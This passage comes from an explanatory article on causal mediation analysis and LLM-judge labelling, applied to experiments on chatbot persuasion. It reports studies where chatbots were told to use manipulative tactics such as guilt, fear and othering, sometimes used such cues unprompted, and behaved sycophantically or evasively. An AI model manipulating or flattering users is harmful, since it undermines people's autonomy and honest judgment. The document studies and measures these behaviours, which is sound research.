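Everything on the right can be estimated from data. The middle term is how often the plain chatbot uses each amount of guilt on people of type x, estimated from the plain condition. By the first part of the assumption, those frequencies also apply to people of type x who went to the manipulative chatbot. The first term is the average outcome after each amount of guilt, estimated from the manipulative condition. By the second part, that average also applies to people of type x who received a different amount. Subtracting the value of the right-hand side from the manipulative group's average outcome gives the natural indirect effect.

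In the invented example, the chatbot with manipulative instructions appealed to guilt with 10% of receptive users and 60% of resistant ones, and each appeal added 5 points to the chance of a belief change. Suppose the plain chatbot appeals to guilt with 5% and 20%. The manipulative instructions then expose an extra 5% of receptive users and an extra 40% of resistant ones to guilt appeals. Multiplying each share by 5 points and averaging across the two equal groups gives the correct indirect effect, 1.1 points. If nobody measured receptivity, X would be empty, and the formula would multiply the overall increase in guilt appeals, 22.5 percentage points, by the misleading difference of −17 points, giving −3.8 points.

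When the relationships are linear and guilt has the same effect in both conditions, the theorem's formula reduces to a × b. Baron and Kenny's method is then correct, provided that sequential ignorability holds.

Randomizing the condition secures the first part of the assumption but not the second. Imai and colleagues show that without the second part, the data in a linear model are compatible with an indirect effect of any size, positive or negative. If the mediator and outcome are both yes-or-no variables, the range is finite but always includes zero. In either case, even an experiment with millions of participants could not establish whether the tactic helped or hurt.

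### Comparing two worlds

The second part of sequential ignorability also covers pairs such as M(0), the guilt a user would encounter from the plain chatbot, and Y(1,m), the same user's response to the manipulative chatbot with guilt set to m. Statisticians call this a cross-world assumption because each user enters only one of those two worlds. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, explain that to observe Y(1, M(0)) directly, researchers would have to put someone in the plain condition, record the guilt, and then put the same person through the manipulative condition with the recorded amount. Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, add that everything would have to return to its original state in between. Researchers can't return someone who has just spent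 ten minutes arguing about wood-burning stoves to their state before the conversation.

Randomizing the guilt appeals as well as the condition lets researchers estimate the average of Y(t,m) for every combination of t and m, and therefore every controlled direct effect. It doesn't solve the problem here, because it doesn't show which users would have received guilt appeals from the plain chatbot without that intervention.

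In some cases, the estimate depends heavily on the cross-world assumption. Suppose an experiment of this kind finds that 50% of users change their belief when the manipulative chatbot doesn't appeal to guilt, and 60% when it does. When the experiment doesn't control guilt appeals, the plain chatbot uses them with 30% of its users, and 40% of its users change their belief. If the cross-world assumption holds, the average of Y(1, M(0)) is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 60% = 53%, and the natural direct effect is 13 points. Without the assumption, the effect could be anywhere from −20 to +40 points, according to Robins and colleagues' formula for the widest possible range.

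Andrews and Didelez describe a hypothetical case in which the assumption fails without any sign in the data. A gene damages the knees of older people and slows their walking. Knee replacement ends this effect because the joint is now artificial. But the gene also makes surgical scars heal badly, which lowers quality of life. The gene therefore affects only walking in people without surgery, and affects quality of life only through scars in people with surgery, so walking speed and quality of life are not confounded within either group. But the people who would walk slowly without surgery are also those who would have a lower quality of life after it.

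Similarly, the plain chatbot might appeal to guilt mainly with parents, while the manipulative one does so on a fixed schedule but also uses a second tactic that parents particularly dislike. Comparisons within either condition would not reveal the problem.

Researchers have long disagreed about whether to rely on such assumptions at all, and *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) divides the field roughly into sceptics and advocates. Persuasion researchers can sometimes avoid the dispute by choosing a comparison condition in which the tactic never occurs. M(0) is then zero for everyone, so Y(1, M(0)) equals Y(1, 0) and the natural direct effect equals a controlled direct effect. Cards without any guilt appeals would meet this condition, but a plain chatbot might not, since the one in Google DeepMind's experiments sometimes used manipulative cues without being told to.

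Software lets researchers partly avoid this problem in a way that medicine does not. If a user types an opening message before seeing anything, researchers can run both sets of instructions on it and check whether the plain chatbot would have replied with guilt. They can then show the user a manipulative reply that contains guilt only if the plain one would have. Nabi and Benkeser (2026) show in *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* that natural effects need no cross-world comparison when a baseline marker encodes the mediator value a person would have had in the reference condition and some further conditions hold. They do not expect such markers to be plausible in most settings. The idea seems workable for a chatbot's first reply, but after that the user is reacting to what they actually read, and nobody knows what they would have typed in the other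 conversation.

### When the user reacts to the condition

The theorem also requires that X include only characteristics that come before the treatment, such as age or the user's first rating. This is a particular problem for conversations. Suppose the manipulative chatbot annoys a user in the second exchange. The annoyance is an effect of the condition, but it also influences which tactics the chatbot tries next and what the user believes at the end, so it is a confounder caused by the treatment.

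Miles points out that even a well-run randomized experiment cannot rule out such confounders. According to *Causal mediation approaches for understanding pathways to inequalities and policy entry points*, they are "almost always" present in research on health inequalities, because social circumstances affect almost every part of life. They are probably as common in long conversations, where each message responds to the one before.

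Measuring annoyance is not enough to separate its effects from those of the later guilt appeals. If researchers ignore it, they attribute its effects to the appeals. If they compare only equally annoyed users, they hold constant part of the condition's effect. They also compare different sorts of people, because the plain chatbot annoys only the most irritable users, whereas the manipulative one annoys many others as well.

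Andrews and Didelez attribute the difficulty to the cross-world assumption. Let L(1) and L(0) be a user's annoyance with the manipulative and plain chatbots, respectively. Both depend on the user's temperament. The plain chatbot's use of guilt, M(0), depends on L(0), and the user's response to the manipulative chatbot, Y(1,m), depends on L(1). M(0) and Y(1,m) are therefore related through temperament, and researchers can observe only one of the two annoyance levels for any user. Tchetgen Tchetgen and Shpitser cite a 2005 proof that natural effects cannot be identified in this situation without additional assumptions, however carefully researchers record the confounder.

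One such assumption, which Robins proposed in 2003 and Imai and colleagues discuss, is that the direct effect is the same at every value of the mediator. For the chatbots, the rest of the manipulative instructions would need to affect a user equally whether the conversation contained heavy appeals to guilt or none. This is hard to believe because the tactics are meant to build on one another, and other statisticians have called the assumption "very restrictive and unrealistic".

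Estimating controlled direct effects requires weaker assumptions. Researchers can estimate them while adjusting for reactions during the conversation, as long as they have measured everything that influenced both the tactics and the outcome.

### Interventional and separable effects

Some statisticians have responded by replacing the natural effects with quantities that are easier to estimate. Interventional effects replace each user's own M(0) with G(0), a random draw from the amounts of guilt that similar users would meet in the plain condition:

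interventional indirect effect = E[Y(1, G(1)) − Y(1, G(0))]

To produce Y(1, G(0)), researchers would have the manipulative chatbot randomly pick one of the amounts of guilt that the plain chatbot used with similar users, and then use that amount whatever the user said. This requires no cross-world assumption, and measured confounders caused by the treatment do not prevent estimation.

The drawback is that a chatbot that assigns guilt at random no longer adapts its use of guilt to the user. Nabi and Benkeser say the result answers a policy question: what would happen if one distribution of the mediator replaced another. That answer does not necessarily reflect how the treatment works. They doubt that anyone would put such a policy into practice, since doctors rarely treat patients at random. A developer could easily program the random assignment but would have little reason to release a chatbot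 that used it.

Miles makes a more basic objection: any measure of an indirect effect should be zero when no individual has one, but interventional effects can be nonzero in that case. Suppose, as before, that half of users receive guilt appeals that don't work on them, while the other half would respond to guilt appeals but never receive them. If researchers cannot tell the halves apart in advance, the lottery assigns guilt appeals to half of each group. A quarter of all users then change their belief, so the interventional effect is 0.25 even though guilt appeals persuaded nobody in the real conversations. Miles proves that with a yes-or-no outcome, the interventional effect can come arbitrarily close to 1/4 or −1/4 when no individual has an indirect effect.

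VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen had argued in 2017 that this would happen only in "extremely unusual settings", because the people whose mediator changes and the people who respond to the mediator would have to be entirely separate groups. Complete separation is unlikely, but even partial separation can distort the size of the effect. A chatbot that uses guilt appeals only on its most stubborn users, for example, would separate the two groups considerably.

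Separable effects are defined by splitting the treatment into components. Robins and colleagues explain them with an example based on one of Pearl's. Smoking raises the risk of a heart attack, partly by raising blood pressure. Suppose that nicotine affects the heart only through blood pressure, and that the other toxins in cigarettes do not affect blood pressure. The direct effect of smoking is then the difference in heart attack risk between smoking nicotine-free cigarettes and not smoking. This definition does not require intervening on blood pressure or imagining the same person both smoking and not smoking. Once nicotine-free cigarettes exist, researchers can test the estimate in a trial.

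A chatbot's instructions may split in a similar way. One paragraph might tell it to appeal to guilt, and another to be persistent and confident. Let g be 1 if the first paragraph is present and p be 1 if the second is, and let Y(g,p) be the outcome:

separable indirect effect = E[Y(1,1) − Y(0,1)]

separable direct effect = E[Y(0,1) − Y(0,0)]

A developer only has to delete a paragraph to create the condition for Y(0,1), whereas a cigarette manufacturer would need a new product. The team can therefore run that condition and measure the average of Y(0,1) instead of inferring it from other data.

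The first difference is the effect of guilt appeals only if the guilt paragraph influences beliefs solely through those appeals and the persistence paragraph doesn't affect the chatbot's use of guilt. Neither assumption is safe, because a chatbot told to use guilt may also become gloomier in tone, and a persistent one may annoy users, who then draw more guilt appeals from it. If so, the experiment doesn't estimate the effect of guilt appeals, but it still gives a sound estimate of the effect of deleting the guilt paragraph, which may be all the developer needs.

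### Whether to do mediation analysis at all

Simonsohn concludes that researchers should generally expect a mediation analysis to be invalid. Anyone who runs one must think that the mediator and the outcome are correlated in the experiment. Simonsohn argues that it would be strange if nothing outside the experiment also made them correlate, and any such outside cause is a confounder. The analysis will also attribute the effects of fear to guilt if the chatbot tends to use both and the researchers measured only guilt. Errors in measuring the mediator can make mediation appear where there is none. The outcome may also influence the mediator, for example if the chatbot changes its tactics once a user starts to be persuaded.

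Bullock, Green and Ha recommend experiments that manipulate the mediator, but they don't think this makes the problem easy. A manipulation aimed at one mediator may also affect others, and if effects differ between users, multiplying the two average effects can still give the wrong average indirect effect. They think studying mechanisms takes a long programme of experiments, which an extra regression at the end of one study cannot replace.

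Defenders of mediation analysis accept most of the criticism of how people have used it. Imai and colleagues say that no one can verify their assumption from the data. They consider it essential to do a sensitivity analysis, which measures how badly an assumption must fail before the conclusion changes. Tchetgen Tchetgen and Shpitser agree. The defence has some force, because the usual alternative is to interpret correlations informally, while mediation analysis at least states the assumption so that critics can dispute it. For example, a researcher who sees that guilt appeals go with smaller belief changes, and concludes that guilt doesn't work, has relied on the second part of sequential ignorability without mentioning it.

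Sensitivity analysis can be less reassuring than it sounds, because its result can depend on the form of the model. Imai and colleagues reanalysed a 1997 experiment in which 136 students watched one of two news reports about a Ku Klux Klan rally, which presented it either as a matter of free speech or as a threat to public order. The public order report lowered tolerance for the Klan by 0.54 points on average, and 0.51 points of that seemed to occur because the report raised concern for public order. In a linear model, only quite strong confounding would have reversed the direction of this indirect effect. When Imai and colleagues dropped the assumption of linearity and reduced the variables to high and low, a very small departure from the assumption of no confounding was enough to leave the direction in doubt. The two tests use different scales, so they are hard to compare directly, but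 the researchers acknowledge that much of the apparent strength of such findings may come from the form of the model rather than the evidence.

The method also covers only confounders that precede the treatment, such as political ideology in the Klan study, and not those that the treatment causes. For example, a chatbot might annoy its users halfway through a conversation, and that annoyance might affect both how guilty they feel and whether they are persuaded. A persuasion study could then pass the test comfortably and still be wrong about the role of guilt.

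## Evidence from labelled transcripts

To learn which tactics persuade people, researchers often start with conversations they already have. They list tactics, label the transcripts where each one appears, and check whether beliefs changed more in those conversations than in the others. An experiment can produce thousands of transcripts, so a language model, known in this role as an LLM judge, usually does the labelling.

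The Google DeepMind study by Akbulut and colleagues combines this method with a randomized comparison of two sets of instructions, so readers can check one kind of evidence against the other.

### The Google DeepMind experiment

The study had 10,101 participants: 3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India. Each took part in one of three domains. In public policy, the researchers randomly assigned each person one of three policies from their own country, such as police use of live facial recognition in Britain or a single national minimum wage in India. In finance, participants divided a hypothetical sum between a stable fund and a risky one, both invented. In health, they chose between two invented supplements, one more effective and the other less likely to cause side effects.

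Each of the three groups described earlier had about a third of the participants. The researchers call the condition where the model had manipulative instructions "explicit steering" and the one where it had only a persuasive goal "non-explicit steering". They compare both with the flip cards.

Participants counted as having strengthened a belief if they moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80, whereas they only had to cross the midpoint to count as having flipped. Each domain also had two behavioural measures, one that cost nothing and one that involved the participant's bonus. In public policy, these were signing a petition and donating to a campaign group. The petition always matched the participant's final opinion, so the number of signatures for the model's side partly reflects how many people the model had already won over.

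The researchers report the results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. In public policy, 31.5% of the card readers who could flip did so, giving odds of 0.46. Under explicit steering, about 49% flipped, giving odds of 0.96, or 2.10 times as high. The chance of flipping was only about 1.6 times as high, so an odds ratio can make the increase seem larger than it is. The table gives all odds ratios relative to the cards, with explicit steering first in each pair.

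| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04 / 0.73 |
| Belief flipped | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79 |
| Commitment without a cost | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Commitment of money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16 / 1.02 |

In public policy and finance, both versions of the model changed beliefs more than the cards did. In health, the version without manipulative instructions strengthened beliefs less often than the cards. The researchers suggest that the model's safety training on health topics made it stick closely to the information in its instructions, and participants did find the model repetitive on those topics.

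The explicitly steered model did reliably better than the other version in only three of the twelve comparisons: strengthened beliefs in finance, and both belief measures in health. In public policy, explicit steering made no reliable difference to any outcome, although it raised the cue rate from 8.8% to 30.3%. Participants barely noticed the change. On a five-point scale for balance, they gave the explicitly steered model an average of 3.50 and the other version 3.70.

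Akbulut and colleagues conclude that using more manipulative cues does not necessarily make manipulation more successful. That is a reasonable reading, but the results do not rule out an effect large enough to matter. None of the twelve odds ratios was lower under explicit steering. In public policy, about 49% of those who could flip did so under explicit steering, compared with 45.7% under non-explicit steering. The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from roughly 3 points in favour of non-explicit steering to 10 points in favour of explicit steering, and an extra 10 points would matter a great deal in a referendum campaign.

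### Which cues went with belief change?

The most common cues were appeals to fear, othering and maligning, and appeals to guilt. Akbulut and colleagues correlated the presence of each cue in a conversation with the four outcomes, leaving out cues with 100 or fewer observations. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to end in a belief change. A belief change was more likely in conversations with othering and maligning, and in those where the model raised doubts about the user's environment, for instance by questioning the news media. No cue correlated significantly with petitions or donations.

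These correlations come only from the public policy conversations, because the researchers validated their judge in that domain. The researchers adjusted for the number of tests when comparing conditions, but not when testing the correlations. Eight cues and four outcomes would make up to 32 correlations, and one or two of 32 would pass the ordinary significance thresholds by chance. The researchers also corrected a data-filtering error after the first version of the paper, so anyone quoting the results should check which version they come from.

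The choice of topic may explain some of the pattern. One of the three American policies was to end federal funding for the public broadcasters NPR and PBS. A chatbot arguing for that can hardly avoid casting doubt on the media, whoever it is talking to. If people changed their minds more readily about broadcasters than about the other policies, casting doubt would look persuasive even if it had no effect.

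The study counts belief change as flips, which only people who began on the opposite side from the model can make, so the correlation doesn't mix opponents with supporters. But an opponent who starts at 45 needs to move only 6 points to flip, while one who starts at 5 needs to move 46. If the model appealed to guilt more often with firmer opponents, guilt appeals would be correlated with fewer flips even if they had no effect on belief.

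Conversation length could also distort the correlations, because a cue has more chances to appear in a longer conversation, and people who resist may well talk for longer than people who agree at once. If each reply independently had an 8.8% chance of containing a cue, a conversation with five replies would have a 37% chance of containing at least one, and a conversation with ten would have a 60% chance.

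The negative correlations therefore have at least two possible explanations. Appeals to fear and guilt may put people off, or the model may have used them on people who were already resisting, as in the earlier guilt example.

The randomized comparison helps somewhat to choose between the two explanations. Fear and guilt appeals were among the most common cues in every condition, so the manipulative instructions almost certainly produced more of both. If these appeals put many people off, the explicitly steered model should have changed fewer minds about public policy than the other version, but it changed slightly more. This counts against a large backfire effect, although another tactic, such as othering, could have offset one. The resistant-user explanation fits the result without assuming an offsetting tactic.

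However, it doesn't explain why othering and doubt had positive correlations. To explain those, we would have to suppose that the model used these tactics mostly with receptive users, perhaps because someone who complains about politicians or journalists invites agreement. That is plausible but needs its own evidence. It would also be useful to check in the transcripts whether users' objections tend to come before the guilt appeals.

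Akbulut and colleagues report "no clean mapping" between cues and success. This describes their data fairly, but it doesn't show that the cues have no effect.

### How far to trust an LLM judge

To validate the judge, the DeepMind researchers collected 499 model replies from 271 conversations, some with real people and some simulated. Crowd workers gave 5,401 labels, and experts and the researchers themselves added more. The researchers then ran two tests.

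The first test used clear examples, each labelled by two to five university experts. The judge's labels matched the experts' in 94.8% of cases. It flagged 93.8% of the real cues, and 92.8% of its flags were correct. For each cue, the second test used up to 100 replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, so it included many borderline cases and no obvious negatives. Two people labelled each reply, and the judge's accuracy against their labels was 57.3%.

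The human raters often disagreed with each other on the hard cases too, which limits how well any judge could have done. The definitions make disagreement likely. A fear appeal, for example, must exaggerate or invent a danger, so someone labelling a warning about wood smoke has to know how dangerous wood smoke is.

Labelling tactics seems to be harder than labelling opinions. In Jiang and colleagues' study of debates with a chatbot, human reviewers confirmed 90.2% of the labels for changes in position, but the score for persuasion strategies was 73.3%.

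Neither DeepMind test measures the judge's accuracy in ordinary conversations, because the first left out the hard cases and the second consisted largely of them. Cues are also much rarer in ordinary conversations than in a test set, so a flag is more likely to be wrong there even if the judge is just as good.

An example shows why. A judge's sensitivity is the share of real cues that it flags, and its specificity is the share of clean replies that it leaves unflagged. Suppose that 9% of replies contain a cue, the sensitivity is 0.94 and the specificity is 0.95. That specificity is an assumption, but it is close to what the three published figures imply if they describe a single pool of labels. Out of 10,000 replies, the judge would produce these results:

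| | Cue present | Cue absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 846 | 455 | 1,301 |
| Not flagged | 54 | 8,645 | 8,699 |
| Total | 900 | 9,100 | 10,000 |

Only 65% of the flags are correct, because replies without a cue are so common that even the judge's low error rate on them produces many false flags. The published figures imply that about 39% of the test replies contained a cue, so the same error rates made a much smaller share of the flags wrong in the test.

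False flags also make a tactic look weaker than it is. Suppose that each reply in the table comes from a separate conversation, and that belief change follows 50% of the conversations with the cue and 40% of those without it. Among the flagged conversations, the rate would be 65% × 50 + 35% × 40 = 46.5%. Among the unflagged ones it would be 40.1%, because few of them contain the cue. The true difference of 10 points would shrink to 6.4, a loss of about a third. In general:

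observed difference = true difference × (share of flagged cases with the cue − share of unflagged cases with the cue)

The example takes 9% as the true rate, but the 8.8% in the DeepMind study is the share of replies that the judge flagged. The two are related as follows:

flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

With the same sensitivity and specificity, a flagged share of 8.8% would mean that only 4.3% of replies contained a cue and that fewer than half of the flags were correct. In the explicitly steered condition, the true share would be 28.4%, and 88% of the flags would be correct. The manipulative instructions would then have multiplied the cue rate by more than six, rather than by the reported three and a half.

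The real judge probably did better than this. It looked for eight cues, and if it had wrongly flagged each one in 5% of clean replies, independently of the others, it would have flagged about a third of clean replies for at least one cue, far more than 8.8%. But the correlations concern individual cues, some of which are rare. If a cue appears in 1% of replies, only about half of its flags would be correct even at a specificity of 0.99.

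All this assumes that the judge's errors are unrelated to the outcome. If they are related, they can create an association where none exists. For example, 400 of 1,000 conversations might end in a belief change, with no guilt appeals in any of them. A user who is changing their mind may say that they feel bad about their old view, and the judge may mistake this for evidence of a guilt appeal. If the judge wrongly flags 10% of the conversations that end in a belief change and 2% of the rest, it would flag 52 conversations. Of these, 40 (77%) would end in a belief change, compared with 38% of the unflagged ones, so guilt appeals would appear to raise the rate of belief change by 39 percentage points.

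The error could also run the other way, if the judge took a resistant user's complaint about scare tactics as proof that the model had used them. Hiding the user's messages from the judge reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because the model's replies often repeat what the user has said. The judge may also confuse two tactics. If it sometimes labels othering as a fear appeal, the fear-appeal label will pick up part of othering's correlation with belief change.

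### Tactics that depend on how the conversation is going

Two other studies give clearer evidence that tactics depend on the user. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 people on immigration and the US minimum wage. In the first, chatbots raised support for in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video of a human advocate. In the second, models from 2025 argued against each participant's existing view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 persuaded the most people, moving 18.7% to its side beyond the placebo group, and Grok 4 persuaded the fewest, at 11.8%.

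The researchers drew their list of persuasion strategies from the transcripts instead of fixing it in advance. They gave a language model batches of conversations from different chatbots and asked it what might explain why some chatbots were more persuasive. They merged its suggestions into ten strategies, and a second model, GPT-5.2, rated 4,790 conversations from 1 to 5 on each strategy. A human assistant also rated 100 of them. The human and model ratings were positively correlated for all ten strategies, but agreement was lower for collaborative framing and hedging.

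Chen and colleagues then estimated how much further opinion moved, on a five-point scale, with each extra point on a strategy's rating. Three of the results stand out:

| Strategy | Change in opinion per rating point |
|---|---|
| Suggesting action outside the chat | +0.379 |
| Citing sources, evidence and numbers | +0.007 |
| Challenging or rebutting the user | −0.334 |

We would expect both large coefficients if the user's attitude determined the chatbot's strategy. A chatbot can rebut only a user who has raised an objection, so the conversations with the most rebuttals have the most resistant users. Suggestions to sign a petition or phone a state representative make most sense once someone has started to agree. If the first coefficient measured the causal effect of these suggestions, raising their rating from 1 to 5 would move opinion by 1.5 points on a five-point scale, which is a large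 effect to expect from suggesting a phone call.

The researchers warn that the strategy "may change in response to participants' receptiveness", and they call the coefficients associations. They found nearly the same coefficients when they compared only conversations with the same model and prompt, and they rightly conclude that differences between models don't explain the associations. In those comparisons, a strategy can vary only with the issue, the side the model is arguing for, the user, and the randomness in the model's output. Only the variation due to that randomness can safely be treated as accidental.

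The researchers randomly assigned some chatbots a prompt that told them to rely on information, which provides a partial check on the result for sources. Overall, this prompt was no more persuasive than a plain one, which agrees with the near-zero coefficient. But the results differed widely between models. The information prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points and cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. A single coefficient for all the models would miss it if citing evidence made one model more persuasive and another less. The prompt may also have changed more than the number of sources a chatbot cited.

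*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. Participants talked aloud with GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. The researchers told the model to take one side or the other, or gave it no position. A control group recorded their own views without talking to a model. The full sample was 616 people.

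On a scale from 0 ("not far enough") to 10 ("too far"), the model moved people by 0.96 points when it argued for "not far enough" and by 0.38 when it argued for "too far". With no assigned position, it still moved them 0.37 points towards "not far enough". An LLM judge also checked whether the model had engaged with the reasons that users gave for their opinions, and how often it did depended heavily on whether they agreed with it:

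| Position assigned to the model | Users who agreed | Users who disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Feminism has not gone far enough | 95.0% | 82.7% |
| Feminism has gone too far | 91.7% | 24.5% |

A test of whether engaging with people's reasons is persuasive would, if it used the "too far" transcripts, mostly compare people who already agreed with the model with people who didn't. The gap in engagement between these groups is 67 points in one condition and 12 in the other, even though the model and topic are the same, so a correction calculated for one condition would be wrong for the other.

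The model was more evasive when it argued that feminism had gone too far. It hedged in 89% of those conversations, compared with 56% to 66% in the other two conditions, and changed the subject about twice as often. It also persuaded people less, but evasion may not have been the cause, because a lack of good arguments for the position could explain both. Frantzi and colleagues think the model's training had left it leaning against the position, though they acknowledge that widely accepted arguments for it may be scarcer.

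Neither study measures whether chatbots use guilt or fear appeals in particular on resistant users, but both make that explanation of the DeepMind correlations more believable. The chatbot's tendency to give way to users in Jiang and colleagues' debates does too.

### When labels do not correlate with belief change

Some studies find no correlation between labelled tactics and belief change. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) collected 1,035 conversations in which people asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. In some conversations the model had a hidden incentive, which could be harmful, such as encouraging unnecessary spending, or prosocial, such as pointing people to cheaper options. The researchers also varied whether the model had the user's personal details. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and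 after talking to the model. The dataset and the taxonomy behind it are both called PUPPET.

They then ran several existing tests for manipulation and deception on the conversations. A detector developed for courtroom dialogue had a correlation of 0.039 with the size of the belief change, and one developed on film dialogue had a correlation of −0.022. Neither was distinguishable from zero. Only a general rating of how persuasive the conversation was had a significant correlation, 0.137, which accounts for about 2% of the variation in belief change. Even that correlation may partly reflect what the users wrote, because a user conceding a point is a good reason to rate the conversation as persuasive.

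With over a thousand conversations, chance alone would rarely produce a correlation further from zero than 0.06, so the study was likely to detect even a modest link. But the researchers used the absolute size of each change, so someone who moved 20 points away from the model's goal has the same score as someone who moved 20 points towards it. If a tactic turned a 10-point move away from the goal into a 10-point move towards it, this measure would show no effect.

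The correlation can be low even if the detectors are good at detecting manipulation, as Shen and colleagues point out, because manipulation can fail to change someone's mind. It can also be low even if manipulation has an effect, because the model may have manipulated resistant users the most.

Frantzi and colleagues report a similar result for sycophancy. Their judge found it in 98.2% of the conversations in which the model had no assigned position and in about 87% of the others. It had no association with opinion change (a coefficient of −0.05 on the 0–10 scale), but only roughly 40 conversations were not sycophantic. The coefficient's 95% confidence interval, from about −0.5 to 0.4, includes an effect as large as that of the whole "too far" conversation.

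A single coefficient could also hide an effect of flattery. Flattery is likely to reinforce people's existing views, pushing some towards "too far" and others towards "not far enough", and those shifts could cancel out. The researchers found no significant sign that the association depended on people's initial opinions, but that test relies on the same 40 or so conversations.

Their judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with a human coder on 92.1% of labels in 19 test transcripts, averaged across everything it labelled. A high agreement rate means less for a label as common as sycophancy, since a judge that always answered "yes" would be right about nine times out of ten. Using a model from a different company was a sensible precaution against the judge sharing the chatbot's tendencies, whereas Shen and colleagues used GPT-4o as both chatbot and judge.

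People who had talked to a sycophantic model felt that it agreed with them more and rated it as more persuasive. But sycophancy had no detectable link with how far their opinions moved, so it is risky to ask users which of a model's behaviours changed their minds.

### Description, prediction and hypotheses

Labelled transcripts are most reliable as a record of what models do. The 8.8% cue rate under non-explicit steering suggests that a model with a persuasive goal will sometimes use manipulative cues without being told to. That finding depends on the judge's accuracy, but not on assumptions about which users received the cues.

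Transcripts can also help predict belief change. Shen and colleagues gave four language models each conversation and the user's initial rating, and asked them to predict the final one. The predicted and actual changes correlated at 0.38 to 0.46, much higher than for any manipulation detector. GPT-4o did best when it had no personal information about the user, but its typical error was still 20 points. The changes themselves had a standard deviation of about 22, so GPT-4o was only slightly better than guessing the average change every time.

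Such predictions could become much more accurate without providing any evidence about tactics. The user's own replies are probably among the best predictors of whether they have been persuaded, and a starting rating of 95 leaves little room for an increase. A model might predict belief change well from the replies and the starting rating alone, without any data on what the chatbot did.

For attribution, these correlations are mainly useful for choosing which tactics to test. Othering and doubts about the media are reasonable candidates after the DeepMind study, and so are guilt appeals, despite their negative correlation. Chen and colleagues say that establishing a strategy's effect would require assigning it at random. Their strongest result, the association between suggestions to phone a representative and belief change, would be a good place to start. If it arises mainly because chatbots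 make these suggestions to people who already agree, most of the association should disappear when the suggestion comes at a random point in the conversation.

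## Adjusting for the conversation when tactics were not randomized

In most existing transcripts, the chatbot chose its own tactics. Researchers can sometimes work out how likely each choice was and correct for it. The correction has to follow the order of events, because each tactic affects the user's next reply, which then affects the next tactic.

The difficulty arises even when the chatbot sends only two messages, either of which may contain a guilt appeal. The user replies to the first message, perhaps with an objection, and rates the belief again after the second. The reply is a confounder for the second appeal, because an objection makes the chatbot more likely to use guilt and is also a sign that the user is hard to persuade. But the reply is also partly an effect of the first appeal, because guilt provokes objections.

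### Why regression fails with or without the user's replies

Suppose a chatbot talks to 2,000 users and opens with an appeal to guilt for a random half of them. The appeal makes 75% of users object, compared with 25% after a neutral opening. In its second message, the chatbot appeals to guilt with 80% of the users who objected and 20% of the others. Without an appeal in the second message, 10% of objectors and 50% of the others change their belief. An appeal in that message raises the rate by 10 percentage points in either group. The opening appeal affects belief only by provoking objections.

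The opening appeal therefore turns half of the users who receive it into objectors, which lowers each objector's outcome by 40 points, so its true effect is −20 points. The true effect of the second appeal is +10 points.

| Opening message, second message | Users | Belief change in the transcripts | Belief change if everyone got this sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, neutral | 650 | 46.9% | 40% |
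| Neutral, guilt | 350 | 37.1% | 50% |
| Guilt, neutral | 350 | 32.9% | 20% |
| Guilt, guilt | 650 | 23.1% | 30% |

A regression that leaves out the replies compares the percentages in the third column. It estimates an effect of −14 points for the opening appeal and −10 for the second, although the second actually helps. A regression that includes the replies estimates the second appeal's effect correctly but gives the opening appeal an effect of zero, because it compares objectors with other objectors and the opening appeal did its damage by making people object. The opening appeal's true effect is −20 points, which is not between the two estimates.

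Zhou and Wodtke (*Residual Balancing Weights for Marginal Structural Models*, 2018) call this over-control. They add that adjusting for the replies can mean comparing different sorts of people, as in the earlier example of equally annoyed users.

### Weighting by how unlikely the tactics were

Inverse-probability weighting corrects for the replies without holding them constant. Each user counts for more if the tactics they met were unlikely, given what they had said:

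weight = 1 / [P(opening tactic) × P(second tactic | opening tactic, reply)]

Of the 350 users who got a neutral opening and then guilt, 150 had not objected. Their probability of getting that sequence was 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so each has a weight of 10. The other 200 had objected, so their probability was 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and each has a weight of 2.5. After weighting, the 150 count as 1,500 people and the 200 count as 500. In this weighted population of 2,000, a quarter object, as would have happened if the chatbot had given everyone a neutral opening. Belief changes for 60% of the 1,500 and 20% of the 500, or 50% overall. The same arithmetic produces the rest of the table's last column.

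A marginal structural model is an equation for the averages in that column. With a₁ and a₂ equal to 1 when the opening and second messages contain guilt, it is:

E[Y(a₁, a₂)] = 40 − 20a₁ + 10a₂

The equation leaves out the reply because the weighting already adjusts for it. Longer conversations have too many possible sequences to estimate each one separately, so researchers often use a simpler equation that only counts the appeals. In this example, the simpler equation would give an effect of −5 points per appeal, which is wrong for both appeals.

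Weighting can also estimate the effect of a chatbot that chooses its tactics based on the user's replies. If the chatbot always opened neutrally and then used guilt only with users who objected, 42.5% of users would change their belief, compared with 50% if its second message always used guilt.

As in mediation analysis, a tactic must have the same effect whether the chatbot chose it or someone imposed it, and every tactic must have some chance of occurring in every situation. The recorded conversation must also include everything that influenced both the choice of tactic and the outcome. This form of sequential ignorability allows adjustment for replies during the conversation, but researchers then estimate the effects of fixed sequences of tactics rather than the natural indirect effects of mediation analysis.

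### Candidates who attack when they are losing

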